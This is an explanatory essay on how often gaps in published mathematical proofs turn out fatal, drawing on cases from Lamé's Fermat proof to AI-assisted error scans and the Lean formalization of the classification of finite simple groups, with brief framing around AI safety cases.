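# How often small gaps in proofs turn out to be fatal, and what this means for AI safety cases

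## What is a gap in a proof, and when is it fatal?

A mathematical proof derives a statement from axioms, or from statements already proved, by steps that cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Mathematicians leave out of their published proofs the steps they expect a trained reader to supply, and referees, who review papers for journals before publication, mostly let them. Most of the omitted steps are sound, but occasionally one contains a mistake. Some of these mistakes make the whole argument fail or hide a counterexample to the theorem.

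The same habit matters wherever people rely on a long argument that nobody checks in full, such as a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written them for decades, and AI developers have begun to. The writers start from a top claim, such as that a signalling system will never admit two trains to the same stretch of track. They split it into smaller claims and support the smallest ones with tests or analysis. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in the case. For example, they might discover that engineers tested the track sensors only in dry weather. Reviewers also accept some steps because they look standard, just as referees do. Mathematics has a longer record of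 what happens after such steps are accepted, and it is clearer there whether an argument failed.

### Published proofs and formal derivations

A formal derivation is a list of statements in an artificial language. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule fixed in advance, so a machine can check the list without understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* defines a gap in such a derivation as any line that does not follow from earlier lines and the axioms by an explicitly stated rule. The rule must be explicit because a valid argument can still have a gap. "2 + 2 = 4, hence there are infinitely many primes" is valid, since its conclusion cannot be false, but it skips the entire proof.

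Published proofs rarely look like this. They mix ordinary language with symbols. On what Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls the standard view of rigor, a competent person could turn a good proof into a formal derivation if a doubt arose. It is hard to define "gap" on this view. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, tried three definitions. If a gap is any inference that nobody has formally derived, almost every accepted proof is full of gaps. If it is any inference that nobody could formally derive, an author could go straight from the axioms to a hard theorem and leave no gap. If it is any inference that nobody could *routinely* derive, the definition depends on what "routinely" means, and people who formalize proofs find that the work is almost never routine. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence,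 and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and deny that being formalizable is either necessary or sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value.

For estimating how often arguments fail, we can define a gap as a place in an argument where the written steps do not establish what the next step relies on. A routine step is one that the author or reviewer accepts without checking in detail because it looks standard. Many gaps occur in routine steps, but a routine step can be complete as written, and a gap can also occur in the passage that readers check most carefully.

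Authors leave steps out for good and bad reasons. Omitting what any colleague could reconstruct makes the new idea easier to find. Easwaran (2009) notes in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* that some steps get only the phrase "It is easy to see that". Frans and Kosolosky (2014) recall in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice* two older terms for leaving steps out, from the mathematician Philip Davis. An author *splices* by citing a known theorem and leaving the reader to check that its conditions hold, and *skips* by omitting steps out of boredom or in the belief that everyone can follow. Authors also rely on some facts that specialists know but nobody has written down.

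A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean or Isabelle, that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Formalization means rewriting a statement and its proof in the language of such a program, which forces somebody to fill every gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georges Gonthier formalized proofs of the four-colour theorem and, with colleagues, the odd order theorem, Thomas Hales formalized a proof of the Jordan curve theorem, and each time they found and closed a number of gaps. Formalization was long rare because it took so much work, but that has changed. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that when OpenAI settled a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow, it posted a Lean proof alongside the readable one, and that several other recent AI results also came with Lean proofs. A proof assistant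 will still accept a correct proof of a misformalization, which is a formal statement that doesn't mean the same thing as the original.

### Fallis's kinds of gap

In *Intentional Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2003), the philosopher Don Fallis sorted gaps by what the author had done before writing the proof down.

- An *inferential gap*: the sequence of propositions that the author has in mind is not a proof. Example: an author divides both sides of an equation by a − b and overlooks that a may equal b.
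- An *enthymematic gap*: the author has a full sequence in mind but does not state all of it. Example: "a short calculation gives the bound", where the calculation fills two pages of the author's notebook.
- An *untraversed gap*: the author has not tried to verify directly that each proposition follows from earlier ones by a basic inference, one that mathematicians accept without further argument. Example: "the case of odd n is similar", from an author who worked out only the even case.

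Hamami reads these as failures of evaluation, of communication and of performance. They can coincide. If the odd case is not similar, the untraversed gap conceals an inferential one, and this combination is the harmful one. The printed words may be identical in every case. An author may write "It is easy to see that" after working out the step, while only hoping that it holds, or when mistaken about it, and a referee who has only the paper cannot always tell which.

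Fallis also claimed that some gaps are *universally untraversed*, meaning that no mathematician has ever worked through the missing steps, and that the community at least sometimes accepts proofs containing them. Frans and Kosolosky report that he admitted undeniable examples are hard to cite. Hamami adds a kind of gap that depends on when the proof is read. Euclid read some facts off his diagrams, and for two thousand years careful people considered this rigorous. Those steps are gaps by present standards, though Euclid broke no rule of his own time.

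### What can happen once someone finds a gap

Whether a gap matters depends on what people manage to do about it. A gap is repairable if somebody can close it while keeping the method and the stated result. It is fatal to the proof if the proof's own method cannot close it, even if the result is true. It is fatal to the result if it hides the fact that the stated result is false. Any gap that is fatal to the result is also fatal to the proof, because no sound method can prove a false statement.

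| Outcome | The proof | The result as stated |
|---|---|---|
| The author fills the gap in a few lines | Repairable gap | Stands |
| Someone closes the gap with a new argument | Repairable gap if the method survives; otherwise fatal to the proof | Stands |
| The author narrows the result with an added hypothesis | Gap fatal to the proof of the original statement | False, or unknown for the cases left out |
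| The author withdraws the result and nobody knows whether it is true | Gap fatal to the proof, as far as anyone can tell | Unknown |
| Someone shows that the result is false | Gap fatal to the proof | Gap fatal to the result |

The row on added hypotheses causes the most trouble in counting. For example, the claim that every prime number is odd is false without the words "greater than 2", so a strict reader would call the gap fatal to the result. Most mathematicians would call it a slip and add the words. Two people could therefore count quite different numbers of false theorems in the same list of errors.

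Usage in the literature also varies. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro calls an error "fatal" if it makes the argument incorrect as stated, and "fixable" if experts could correct it without significant new mathematics. A misplaced sign can be both fatal and fixable in his terms, but under the definitions above it is only repairable.

His examples also show that verdicts can change. Camille Jordan tried to prove that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into exactly two connected pieces. For some time mathematicians thought his argument hopeless, and the first widely accepted proof, by Oswald Veblen, used entirely different methods. Later readers, including Hales, reread Jordan's proof and found its flaws small and repairable. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, a famous statement about three-dimensional spaces, were received more favorably.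 The readers who worked through them found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but no serious problem that his own methods could not correct. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, attributes such recoveries to a proof plan robust enough to survive the flaw.

### Lamé's proof of 1847

Fermat's Last Theorem states that for n greater than 2 no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. It is enough to prove this for n = 4, which Fermat's own methods cover, and for every odd prime. On 1 March 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had proved the theorem.

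His idea was to break the left-hand side into factors. Let ζ be a complex number other than 1 whose p-th power is 1. Then

xᵖ + yᵖ = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) ⋯ (x + ζᵖ⁻¹y),

and if x, y and z solve Fermat's equation, this product equals zᵖ. Among ordinary whole numbers, when factors with no common divisor multiply to a perfect p-th power, each factor is itself a p-th power: 4 × 9 is the square of 6, and both 4 and 9 are squares. Lamé carried this over to the new factors. He meant to use it to build a smaller solution, then a smaller one still, and so on without end, which is impossible for positive whole numbers.

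The step from the product to its factors works for whole numbers because every whole number splits into primes in only one way. Lamé assumed the same of the numbers one can build from ζ with whole-number coefficients. His assumption was understandable, because the property also holds for the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole, as MathPages' *Kummer's Objection* notes. But Lamé was working with a wider class, and the property can fail in other systems. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, a simpler system than any of Lamé's, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further.

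Joseph Liouville, who had suggested the approach to Lamé, spoke next at the same meeting and doubted this step. Mathematicians spent the following weeks trying to prove it. MacTutor's *Fermat's last theorem* records that Pierre Wantzel announced a proof on 15 March. His argument was correct for n = 2, 3 and 4, but he then claimed that "one easily sees that the same argument applies" to the remaining cases, which is false. On 24 May Liouville read out a letter from Ernst Kummer in Breslau, translated in the University of Oxford's *The Quest for Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Kummer wrote that unique factorization does not hold in general for these numbers. He had published this three years earlier, in a Latin memoir that seems to have been unknown in France.

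Unique factorization first fails at p = 23. Kummer partly replaced it by introducing what he called ideal complex numbers, extra factors that make factorization unique again. With them, each of Lamé's factors corresponds to the p-th power of an ideal number, and the argument works if that ideal number is an actual number. Kummer could guarantee this for the primes now called regular. A prime p is regular if it divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers B₂, B₄, …, Bₚ₋₃.

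Of the 24 odd primes below 100, Lamé's assumption of unique factorization is true for the seven from 3 to 19. Martin explains in *Number Theory* that unique factorization would be enough to prove the theorem for such an exponent. Lamé's text still needed work even for these primes, since Kummer wrote in his letter that it was flawed in several other respects. For another 14 primes, beginning with 23, the assumption is false, but Kummer's theory still proves the theorem. Neither argument is enough for the remaining three, 37, 59 and 67, which are not regular.

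So the gap was fatal to the proof as a proof for all exponents. Kummer's rescue combined two rows of the table, a new argument and a result narrowed to regular primes. Nobody knew whether the gap was also fatal to the result until 1995, when Andrew Wiles published a proof of the full theorem by quite different methods, after repairing a gap in his own proof. Kummer's new argument also had a problem, because its theory of ideal numbers contained a serious flaw that went uncorrected for ten years, according to *The background of Kummer's proof of Fermat's last theorem for regular primes* (Edwards, 1975).

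### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The question "How often are proofs wrong?" can mean several things, and the answers differ by orders of magnitude. As an invented example, suppose a field has published 1,000 proofs with 50 routine steps each. Careful readers find one error in each of 300 proofs, always in a routine step. Of those 300 errors, 30 are fatal to the proof, and 3 of those are also fatal to the result.

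The chance that an accepted argument contains an error is then 30%. The fatal share, the fraction of the errors found that are fatal, is 10% for errors fatal to the proof and 1% for errors fatal to the result. The chance that a given routine step hides an error fatal to the proof is 30 in 50,000, or 0.06%. Someone could quote any of these figures as the field's error rate.

Different people need different figures. A referee who has already found an error needs the share of errors that are fatal, and 10% is too high to safely assume that the author can repair the proof. A referee deciding whether to check one more standard-looking step needs the chance that the step contains a fatal error, and 0.06% may well be too low to justify an afternoon's work. Someone who plans to build on a published theorem needs the chance that its proof contains a fatal error, which is 3%. This last figure depends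 heavily on the proof's length. If fatal errors occurred independently at a rate of 0.06% per step, an argument with 1,000 routine steps would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one.

Real figures also depend on who looked for errors and how hard, because the fatal share covers only errors that somebody found, and readers find some kinds more easily than others. The share will be low in a survey that includes every misprint and high in a collection of famous retractions, even if both draw on the same literature.

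## How often do careful readers find errors in published proofs?

Few people have tried to count the errors in published proofs. Davis (1972), in *Fidelity in Mathematical Discourse*, repeated a half-joking remark by a past editor of *Mathematical Reviews* that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. The sociologist Greiffenhagen, who quotes the remark, allows that it may be an exaggeration. The cryptographer Bernstein (2025), in *The error rate of algorithm analyses*, quotes Davis's claim that "most proofs in research papers are unchecked other than by the author". If Davis was right, a short list of known errors is poor evidence that errors are rare.

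### One algebraist's reviews

*Mathematical Reviews* publishes reviews of papers that have already appeared elsewhere. According to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, few of its reviewers read the papers carefully, but George Bergman, a ring theorist at Berkeley, did. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) counted the errors that Bergman had reported in his 84 reviews.

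Lamport counted a false statement in a proof or result as an error only if the author had believed it, which excludes misprints. He also excluded mistakes that looked easy to correct. By this standard, 28 of the 84 papers (33%) contained a serious error. In 11 papers (13%), the error was fatal to the result, because a stated result was false. Lamport does not say how many of the other 17 errors the authors could have repaired by their own methods, so the share of papers with an error fatal to the proof could be anywhere from 13% to 33%.

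He had counted the first 51 of these reviews once before, about 25 years earlier, and both times he found 17 papers with errors. Eight of the 17 contained false results, two of them because they relied on theorems from two other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong. Another two of the 51 papers only corrected errors that Bergman had pointed out in earlier reviews, and Lamport thinks they should not have been counted. Some papers in the sample evidently depend on others, so the sample provides less information than 84 unrelated papers would.

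Lamport is somewhat reassured that he counted 17 both times. But on the second count he could not decide about one borderline review, and he classed it as error-free to match his earlier number. Classing it as reporting an error would have given 18, which is still close. The larger problem is that nobody else has published a classification of the reviews, and whether a mistake is an error or a misprint depends on what the author believed, which Lamport had to guess.

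Bergman knows of no reason to expect other fields to differ much from ring theory, but Bernstein can imagine several. Researchers in this one area may have been careless, or the way papers reached Bergman may have favored bad ones. Fields also differ in how much they build on earlier theorems, and a proof that combines many published results fails if any one of them is wrong. Even if we set all this aside and treat the 84 papers as a random sample, the true rate of serious errors could be anywhere from about 24% to 44%.

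People also misquote the figure, and Lamport was one of them. For about ten years he sometimes said in talks that a third of published papers contain incorrect *theorems*, which overstated the rate of false theorems by a factor of two and a half. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) apologized and corrected this to incorrect proofs or theorems.

### Why so few papers have errata

Grcar (2013), in *Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature*, counted the papers for which a journal had published a correction. Bernstein reports that in almost every area of mathematics, well below 1% of papers had one.

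Both numbers can be right, because an error leads to an erratum only if somebody notices it and tells the author, the author agrees and writes a correction, and the journal prints it. If Bergman's rate held everywhere, 333 of every 1,000 papers would contain a serious error, but fewer than 10 would have an erratum. At most 3% of the seriously flawed papers would be corrected in print, and fewer if some errata only fix misprints.

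Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes corrections as part of the community's folklore, while the paper itself remains unchanged. Errata can also take years to appear. Semyon Alesker withdrew a theorem from the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2007, eight years after publishing it there, and anyone counting errata in the meantime would have classed the paper as sound.

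Grcar blamed a culture of perfection that discourages mathematicians from discussing mistakes, and he saw no reason to think they make fewer of them than other researchers do. Bernstein gave one reason they might, which is that anyone can in principle check a complete proof by logic alone, unlike a laboratory result. He also considered Grcar's handful of stories about suppressed errors weak evidence of a general pattern. I have nothing to add in Grcar's favor, because the errata give little more than a lower bound on the error rate, and a true rate of 2% would fit his data about as well as 33%.

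### What language models find

A careful human reader may need days to read one paper. Language models are much faster, and since late 2025 several mathematicians have used them to read papers in bulk. These papers are mostly from arXiv, a repository that does not referee the papers authors post there.

The mathematician Igor Rivin ran the largest of these scans, described in *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025). His system, which he developed with the help of GPT-5 and Claude, attempts its own proof of a paper's theorem, compares the two proofs and gives a verdict, such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong". The error rates he reports range from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview, with 6.1% in category theory, 9.6% in numerical analysis and 11.4% in dynamical systems.

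These figures need a good deal of caution because they are inconsistent. Rivin writes of more than 65,000 papers, but the fields in his table add up to 48,996, with 4,917 errors. For geometric topology, he gives a rate of 6.5% of 13,209 papers in his arXiv summary but 3.6% of 446 in the paper itself. For category theory, he gives both 6.1% and 0%.

More importantly, Rivin doesn't report how many flags a human confirmed. His examples don't inspire much confidence either. He lists seven papers by Leonhard Euler as containing errors, but the verdict for four of them is "both wrong", meaning that the model's own proof failed too. He argues against one of Euler's claims with a series whose exponents are 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and describes the gaps between the exponents as unbounded, though no gap in that list is larger than 2. So Rivin's percentages are rates of flags, and nobody knows what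 fraction of the flags are errors.

Castillo-Ramirez worked on a far smaller scale but checked everything the model flagged. He ran "a few dozen" published papers from his own areas of interest through AI. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. In some cases, the stated theorem had a counterexample. One mistake was in his own 2023 paper, where the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes certain maps, although the theorem still seems to hold. His co-author had noticed this a few months earlier.

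If "a few dozen" means between 24 and 60 papers, the rate is between 8% and 21%. All five of the AI's flags were correct, but a model that is right only 55% of the time could also produce that result. He also says he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

A study by the MathArena project falls between these two in size. Tim Gehrunger, one of the five people who ran it, describes it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team had GPT-6.1 Sol extract each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples, then had each counterexample verified and sorted by severity. A *major* error means a central claim needs reworking, a *minor* one has a simple repair, and an *edge* case is a literal gap in a statement whose intent is clear.

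| Worst counterexample found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Edge | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| None | 35.67% | 60.58% |

In 64% of the earlier papers, the model found a main theorem that is false if read completely literally. Only about one in eleven of those papers had a major error. Because of the missing-hypothesis problem, a strict reader would report an error rate about ten times as high as a forgiving reader would for the same papers.

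Gehrunger thinks the later papers look better mainly because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He adds that models may be worse at finding errors in arguments that are partly AI-written, in which case some of the improvement isn't real. The fall in major errors is also uncertain because 1.46% of 137 papers is only two papers. The fall in minor errors is based on more cases.

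In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's unchecked flags can be trusted, though for papers on machine learning rather than pure mathematics. They had GPT-5 look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading venues, and it flagged something in 99.2% of them. Depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of papers had at least one flag that the model rated as potentially substantive, a category that includes invalid proofs and wrong formulas in main results.

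The team then reviewed 316 flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. On these figures, every 100 flags would include about 83 real mistakes, out of roughly 139 present. The raw count was therefore too low, because the checker missed more mistakes than it falsely flagged. I would not apply this correction to another field or model. The planted mistakes may have been easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and the reviewed flags came only from papers with at least one supposedly substantive mistake.

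The miss rate is similar in research mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test of AI verifiers on arXiv papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight runs per paper, the verifiers missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also raised several flags per paper that matched no known error, but not all of these are necessarily false alarms, since some may well be mistakes that the authors never noticed.

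*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that models also tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, partly because either can involve only a couple of symbols. This matters a lot for figures such as MathArena's, because they depend on which counterexamples count as major.

### Bernstein's doubts about both sides

Bernstein is mainly concerned with algorithm analyses, which are arguments about how fast an algorithm runs and how often it succeeds. He considers two hypotheses about papers with proofs. The first is that fewer than 1% contain an error, because people almost always check proofs carefully. The second is that more than 50% do, because people are overconfident and hardly anyone checks. He thinks the published evidence rules out neither hypothesis.

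The evidence for a high rate is largely anecdotal, apart from Lamport's count. Several authors have complained that nobody reads proofs, and they give troubling examples. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists more such failures, and an October 2026 entry records counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups. Neither the examples nor the list can give us a rate, because we don't know how many proofs they were drawn from.

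The evidence for a low rate is no better. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell call proofs of security an "iron-clad guarantee" in their well-known cryptography textbook, but the first item in the book's errata adds a missing assumption to one of its theorems. Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, called the known flaws in such proofs rare but gave no figures. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes wrote that mathematicians almost always scrutinize the proof of a major result before publication, and supported this with two examples. In reply, Bernstein cites three theorems whose authors withdrew them from top journals years after publication.

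He also rejects the inference that errors are common because some researchers have a computer check their proofs, or that errors are rare because most don't. In January 2025, a search of arXiv gave 106,039 results for "theorem" and 780 for "proof assistant". But authors may avoid proof assistants because the tools are laborious, and those who use them may simply enjoy it. In any case, people's beliefs about the error rate are not independent evidence of it.

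I think Bernstein is a little too harsh on Lamport's data. Twenty-eight serious errors in 84 papers make a rate below 1% very unlikely for the ring theory papers that Bergman received. But Bernstein is right to object to extending Lamport's figure beyond those papers.

### How to measure the rate for one pool of papers

Bernstein proposes determining the error rate for an exactly defined pool instead of for "the literature" as a whole.

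1. Fix the pool. He chose papers that analyze attacks on cryptographic systems and that appeared in 2024 on the preprint server of the International Association for Cryptologic Research.
2. Draw 100 papers at random. He uses a number generator with a known starting point, so that anyone can reproduce the draw, and he skips papers by his own recent co-authors.
3. Settle each paper in public. If somebody writes a version of its proofs that a proof assistant accepts, the paper counts as correct. If somebody finds a counterexample to any step that the paper claims to prove, it counts as wrong.
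4. Take the remaining gaps to the authors, who can sometimes fill them and sometimes withdraw the claim.
5. Compute the range of rates that fits the result, counting papers that are still unresolved first as correct and then as wrong.

The third step separates this from the surveys above. A computer-checked proof or a concrete counterexample leaves much less to argue about. A more careful human reading would not be enough, because the reader may repeat the author's mistake, and a longer write-up can contain the same error as the short one.

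As an invented example, suppose that 30 papers turn out wrong and 60 correct, with 10 unresolved. The error rate in the sample is then between 30% and 40%. With a 95% margin for sampling error, the rate for the whole pool is between about 21% and 50%, which rules out a rate below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding 28 or more wrong papers in a random 84 would be about 1 in 2¹¹³.

Bernstein counts any false step, even one the author could fix in a minute. He does this partly because "serious" is a matter of opinion, and partly because people use theorems as stated. He cites XCB, a standardized disk-encryption method that researchers broke in 2024 despite two refereed proofs of its security. Because he counts even minor errors, his eventual figure will not be comparable with Lamport's and will probably be higher.

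The first paper in his draw shows how much this choice matters. It analyzes an algorithm that looks for a string of bits satisfying certain equations and containing few ones. On each attempt, the algorithm picks a suitable set of positions, called an information set, and accepts only strings with exactly v ones in those positions. Suppose the strings have two bits, the only equation is that the first bit is 1, at most one 1 is allowed in total, and v = 1. The only solution is 10. But the only information set is the second position, where the solution has a 0, so the algorithm never accepts it and runs forever. One input on which it never stops makes the average running time infinite, but the paper claims to prove a finite formula for it.

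Bernstein found and checked this example in less than a day, and the paper was counted as containing an error. He also points out that almost all large inputs have many more information sets than this one. A forgiving reader would call the example an edge case and add a condition to exclude it.

Bernstein expected the correct papers to take longer. Computer-checked proofs for four of his own papers had taken him a few weeks each, and he hoped to get below a week per paper by reusing background lemmas. AI has since made formalization far less work. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) reports that by December 2026 Google DeepMind had released formal versions of about 28,000 papers, with a refuted key result recorded for 1,109 of them. Those refutations do not yet meet Bernstein's standard, because some may refute an incorrect formal version instead of the theorem that the author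 meant.

### The rates side by side

| Method | Papers | What counts | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published errata (Grcar) | Almost every area of mathematics | A printed correction | Well under 1% |
| One careful reader (Lamport) | 84, mostly ring theory | A serious error in a proof or result | 33% |
| | | A false result | 13% |
| AI scan, no reported human confirmation (Rivin) | 48,996 from arXiv | A flag | 3.6% to 13.6% by field |
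| AI flags with a human check (Castillo-Ramirez) | A few dozen, published | A confirmed mistake | Roughly 8% to 21% |
| AI search for counterexamples (Proofs and Prompts) | 656 from arXiv | A central claim that needs reworking | 6% |
| | | Any counterexample, however slight | 64% |
| AI check of machine-learning papers (Bianchi and colleagues) | 2,500, published | A potentially substantive flag | 24% to 36% by venue |
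| | | Any flag | 99% |

Most of the spread comes from differences in what each person counted as an error. MathArena's figure rises from 6% to 64% for the same papers and model when slighter counterexamples are allowed. Effort explains the very low figure at the top, since errata record only errors that somebody found, reported and got into print. Field and refereeing probably matter too, but Rivin's is the only comparison across many fields, and without confirmed flags we can't tell whether dynamical systems has more errors than geometric topology or is just harder for the model.

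The error rate also depends on the kind of search. A search for counterexamples can find false theorems but not broken proofs of true ones. The most comparable figures for false theorems with more than a trivial defect are Lamport's 13% and MathArena's 6%, which agree fairly well given how different the readers and papers were. Only Lamport separately counts serious errors in proofs whose results nobody has shown to be false. He found them in another 17 papers, 20% of his sample.

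## What comes to light when a computer checks every step?

Human readers choose which steps of a proof to read closely, and so, in effect, do language models. Someone formalizing a proof in Lean can't skip a step by writing "it is easy to see that". They must derive the step or leave a placeholder, the keyword *sorry*, and Lean warns about any theorem that depends on one. This makes formalization the best test we have of routine steps.

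For decades, formalization was too slow for a survey of proofs. Gonthier's team spent six years on the odd order theorem and finished in 2012. Hales needed more than a decade for Flyspeck, his formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. He began it because the referees of his original proof were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Formalization confirmed both theorems, but specialists had already studied these famous results for years, so we can infer little from them about ordinary papers. In 2026, AI made it possible to formalize far more.

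### The longest proof in mathematics

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single member of the collection, and every member can be undone by a member. Finite groups break down into *simple* groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The hard part is proving that the list is complete. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

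People found serious gaps in proofs long before computers checked them. In *Nonsolvable Finite Groups All of Whose Local Subgroups Are Solvable, VI*, Thompson (1974) admitted that he had overlooked a group called ²F₄(2) and the simple subgroup containing half its elements. His main theorem listed the simple groups of a certain kind, and this subgroup belonged on the list. The gap was therefore fatal to the theorem as stated, but adding the missing group corrected it.

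In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein announced that the classification was complete, but the proof still lacked the case of the "quasithin" groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap only in 2004, in 1,221 pages, and a further correction followed in 2008, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) quotes Aschbacher as saying that nobody can write such a long and complicated argument without making mistakes.

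The company Axiom released a complete Lean proof on 26 October 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) explains that engineers and mathematicians spent 24 days directing dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. About 1.2 million of those lines came from an earlier project. The team planned 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Agents claimed tasks, searched for existing results, wrote proofs and passed unproved prerequisites to other agents. The finished proof contains no placeholders and assumes only Lean's standard axioms.

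Most of the problems the agents found in the published papers were minor: typographical errors, mistakes in tables and dropped hypotheses. 虎嗅网 puts the total in the hundreds. Axiom singles out 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages. It is not clear how many of the 34 broke a proof. 机器之心 includes some slips of the pen and missing conditions in the 34, whereas Axiom describes the 34 as separate from such slips.

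The 34 may also be an undercount. An agent had to produce a valid proof of each result, but it did not have to follow the printed one. If it found its own argument, a mistake in the printed proof could have gone unnoticed.

### Two published claims that were false

One of the false claims was a lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups, the work that had closed the gap of 1983. The lemma states that two quantities are always equal. The agents found a counterexample in SL₂(5), the group of 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 whose entries come from a number system with five elements. In this group, one quantity is 1 and the other is 2.

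Replacing "equal" with an inequality makes the lemma true. But a later part of the argument relied on the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part to more groups and rework the affected cases.

The most substantial problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, gives the definition in three steps.

1. For a finite group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. A subgroup is normal if one can "divide" G by it to get a smaller group.
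2. An involution is an element t, other than the identity, that gives the identity when applied twice. Its centralizer C(t) is the set of all elements of G that commute with t.
3. G is unbalanced if, for at least one involution t, O(C(t)) does not lie inside O(G).

The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups. Mathematicians use it to infer a whole group's structure from the structure around one involution, and the classification of finite simple groups depends on it.

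Axiom's agents started from a proof that John Walter published in 1986. Walter worked with a restricted family of simple groups and relied on a closure claim, which can easily be mistaken for a routine detail. Roughly, if a group in the family has a symmetry of order two, the simple groups that appear in the centralizer of that symmetry also belong to the family.

It fails for PSL₂(49). This group consists of the 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 and entries in the field with 49 elements, where a matrix and its negative count as the same. Raising every entry to the seventh power is a symmetry of the group. Doing this twice raises every entry to the 49th power, which changes nothing in this field, so the symmetry has order two. It fixes the entries in the smaller field with seven elements, and the matrices with such entries form PSL₂(7). But Walter's family excludes PSL₂(7), because 7 is a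 Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of two.

Axiom could have used a later, "second-generation" proof of the classification, but 虎嗅网 reports that this would have added many new dependencies. The team consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two group theorists who had worked on the original proof. A theory Solomon published in 1976 suggested another route, which the agents followed to state and prove a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops". It gives conditions under which certain simple groups carry over from one subgroup to another. Combined with known results, it yields the Unbalanced Group Theorem in the form the classification needs.

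After the formalization was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter argument that used the original generation's methods instead of the new theorem. So specialists could in principle have repaired the proof decades earlier if anyone had noticed that it needed repair.

Whether a gap is fatal depends on which argument is being judged. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe their argument as an alternative route. It avoids Walter's closure claim instead of repairing it, so the gap is, as far as anyone can tell, fatal to Walter's proof. The gap was repairable for the classification as a whole, because the team replaced one component and kept the overall method and the result.

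### Why the classification survived

The rest of the classification relies only on the statement of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, so any correct proof of it will do. Walter's mistake therefore affected only his own paper. The quasithin lemma did more damage because its statement was false, so the error spread to every later step that had used the equality.

The counterexamples PSL₂(49) and PSL₂(7) refute Walter's claim about the family of groups he studied, but they do not refute the classification, because both are already on its list of finite simple groups, in one of the families of Lie type. Refuting the classification would have required a simple group that is not on the list. Thompson refuted his own theorem this way in 1974, by producing a simple group it had left out. Many people had looked for new simple groups, and a missing one might well have turned up in some other calculation.

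Finally, group theorists had more than one way to reach the same conclusion. Solomon's theory existed by 1976, ten years before Walter's paper. A newer argument in a small field with one known method would not have had such an alternative.

The local errors were still not harmless. The repair took two veterans of the original proof and much new mathematics, and nobody could have known beforehand that it would succeed.

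### Fifty theorems from the *Annals*

The classification is one exceptional theorem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider sample from one of the most selective journals in pure mathematics. Over ten months, the team wrote the statements of the main theorems from 50 papers in Lean by hand, leaving the proofs to others. They reviewed each file themselves, then had AI models audit it three times.

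The audits showed that the theorems of 7 of the 50 papers (14%) were false as printed, because the authors had left out a mostly trivial assumption. For example:

- A theorem by Manjul Bhargava about random polynomials of degree n is false for n = 2 and needs the condition n ≥ 3.
- A theorem by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao about a set A needs A to have at least one element.
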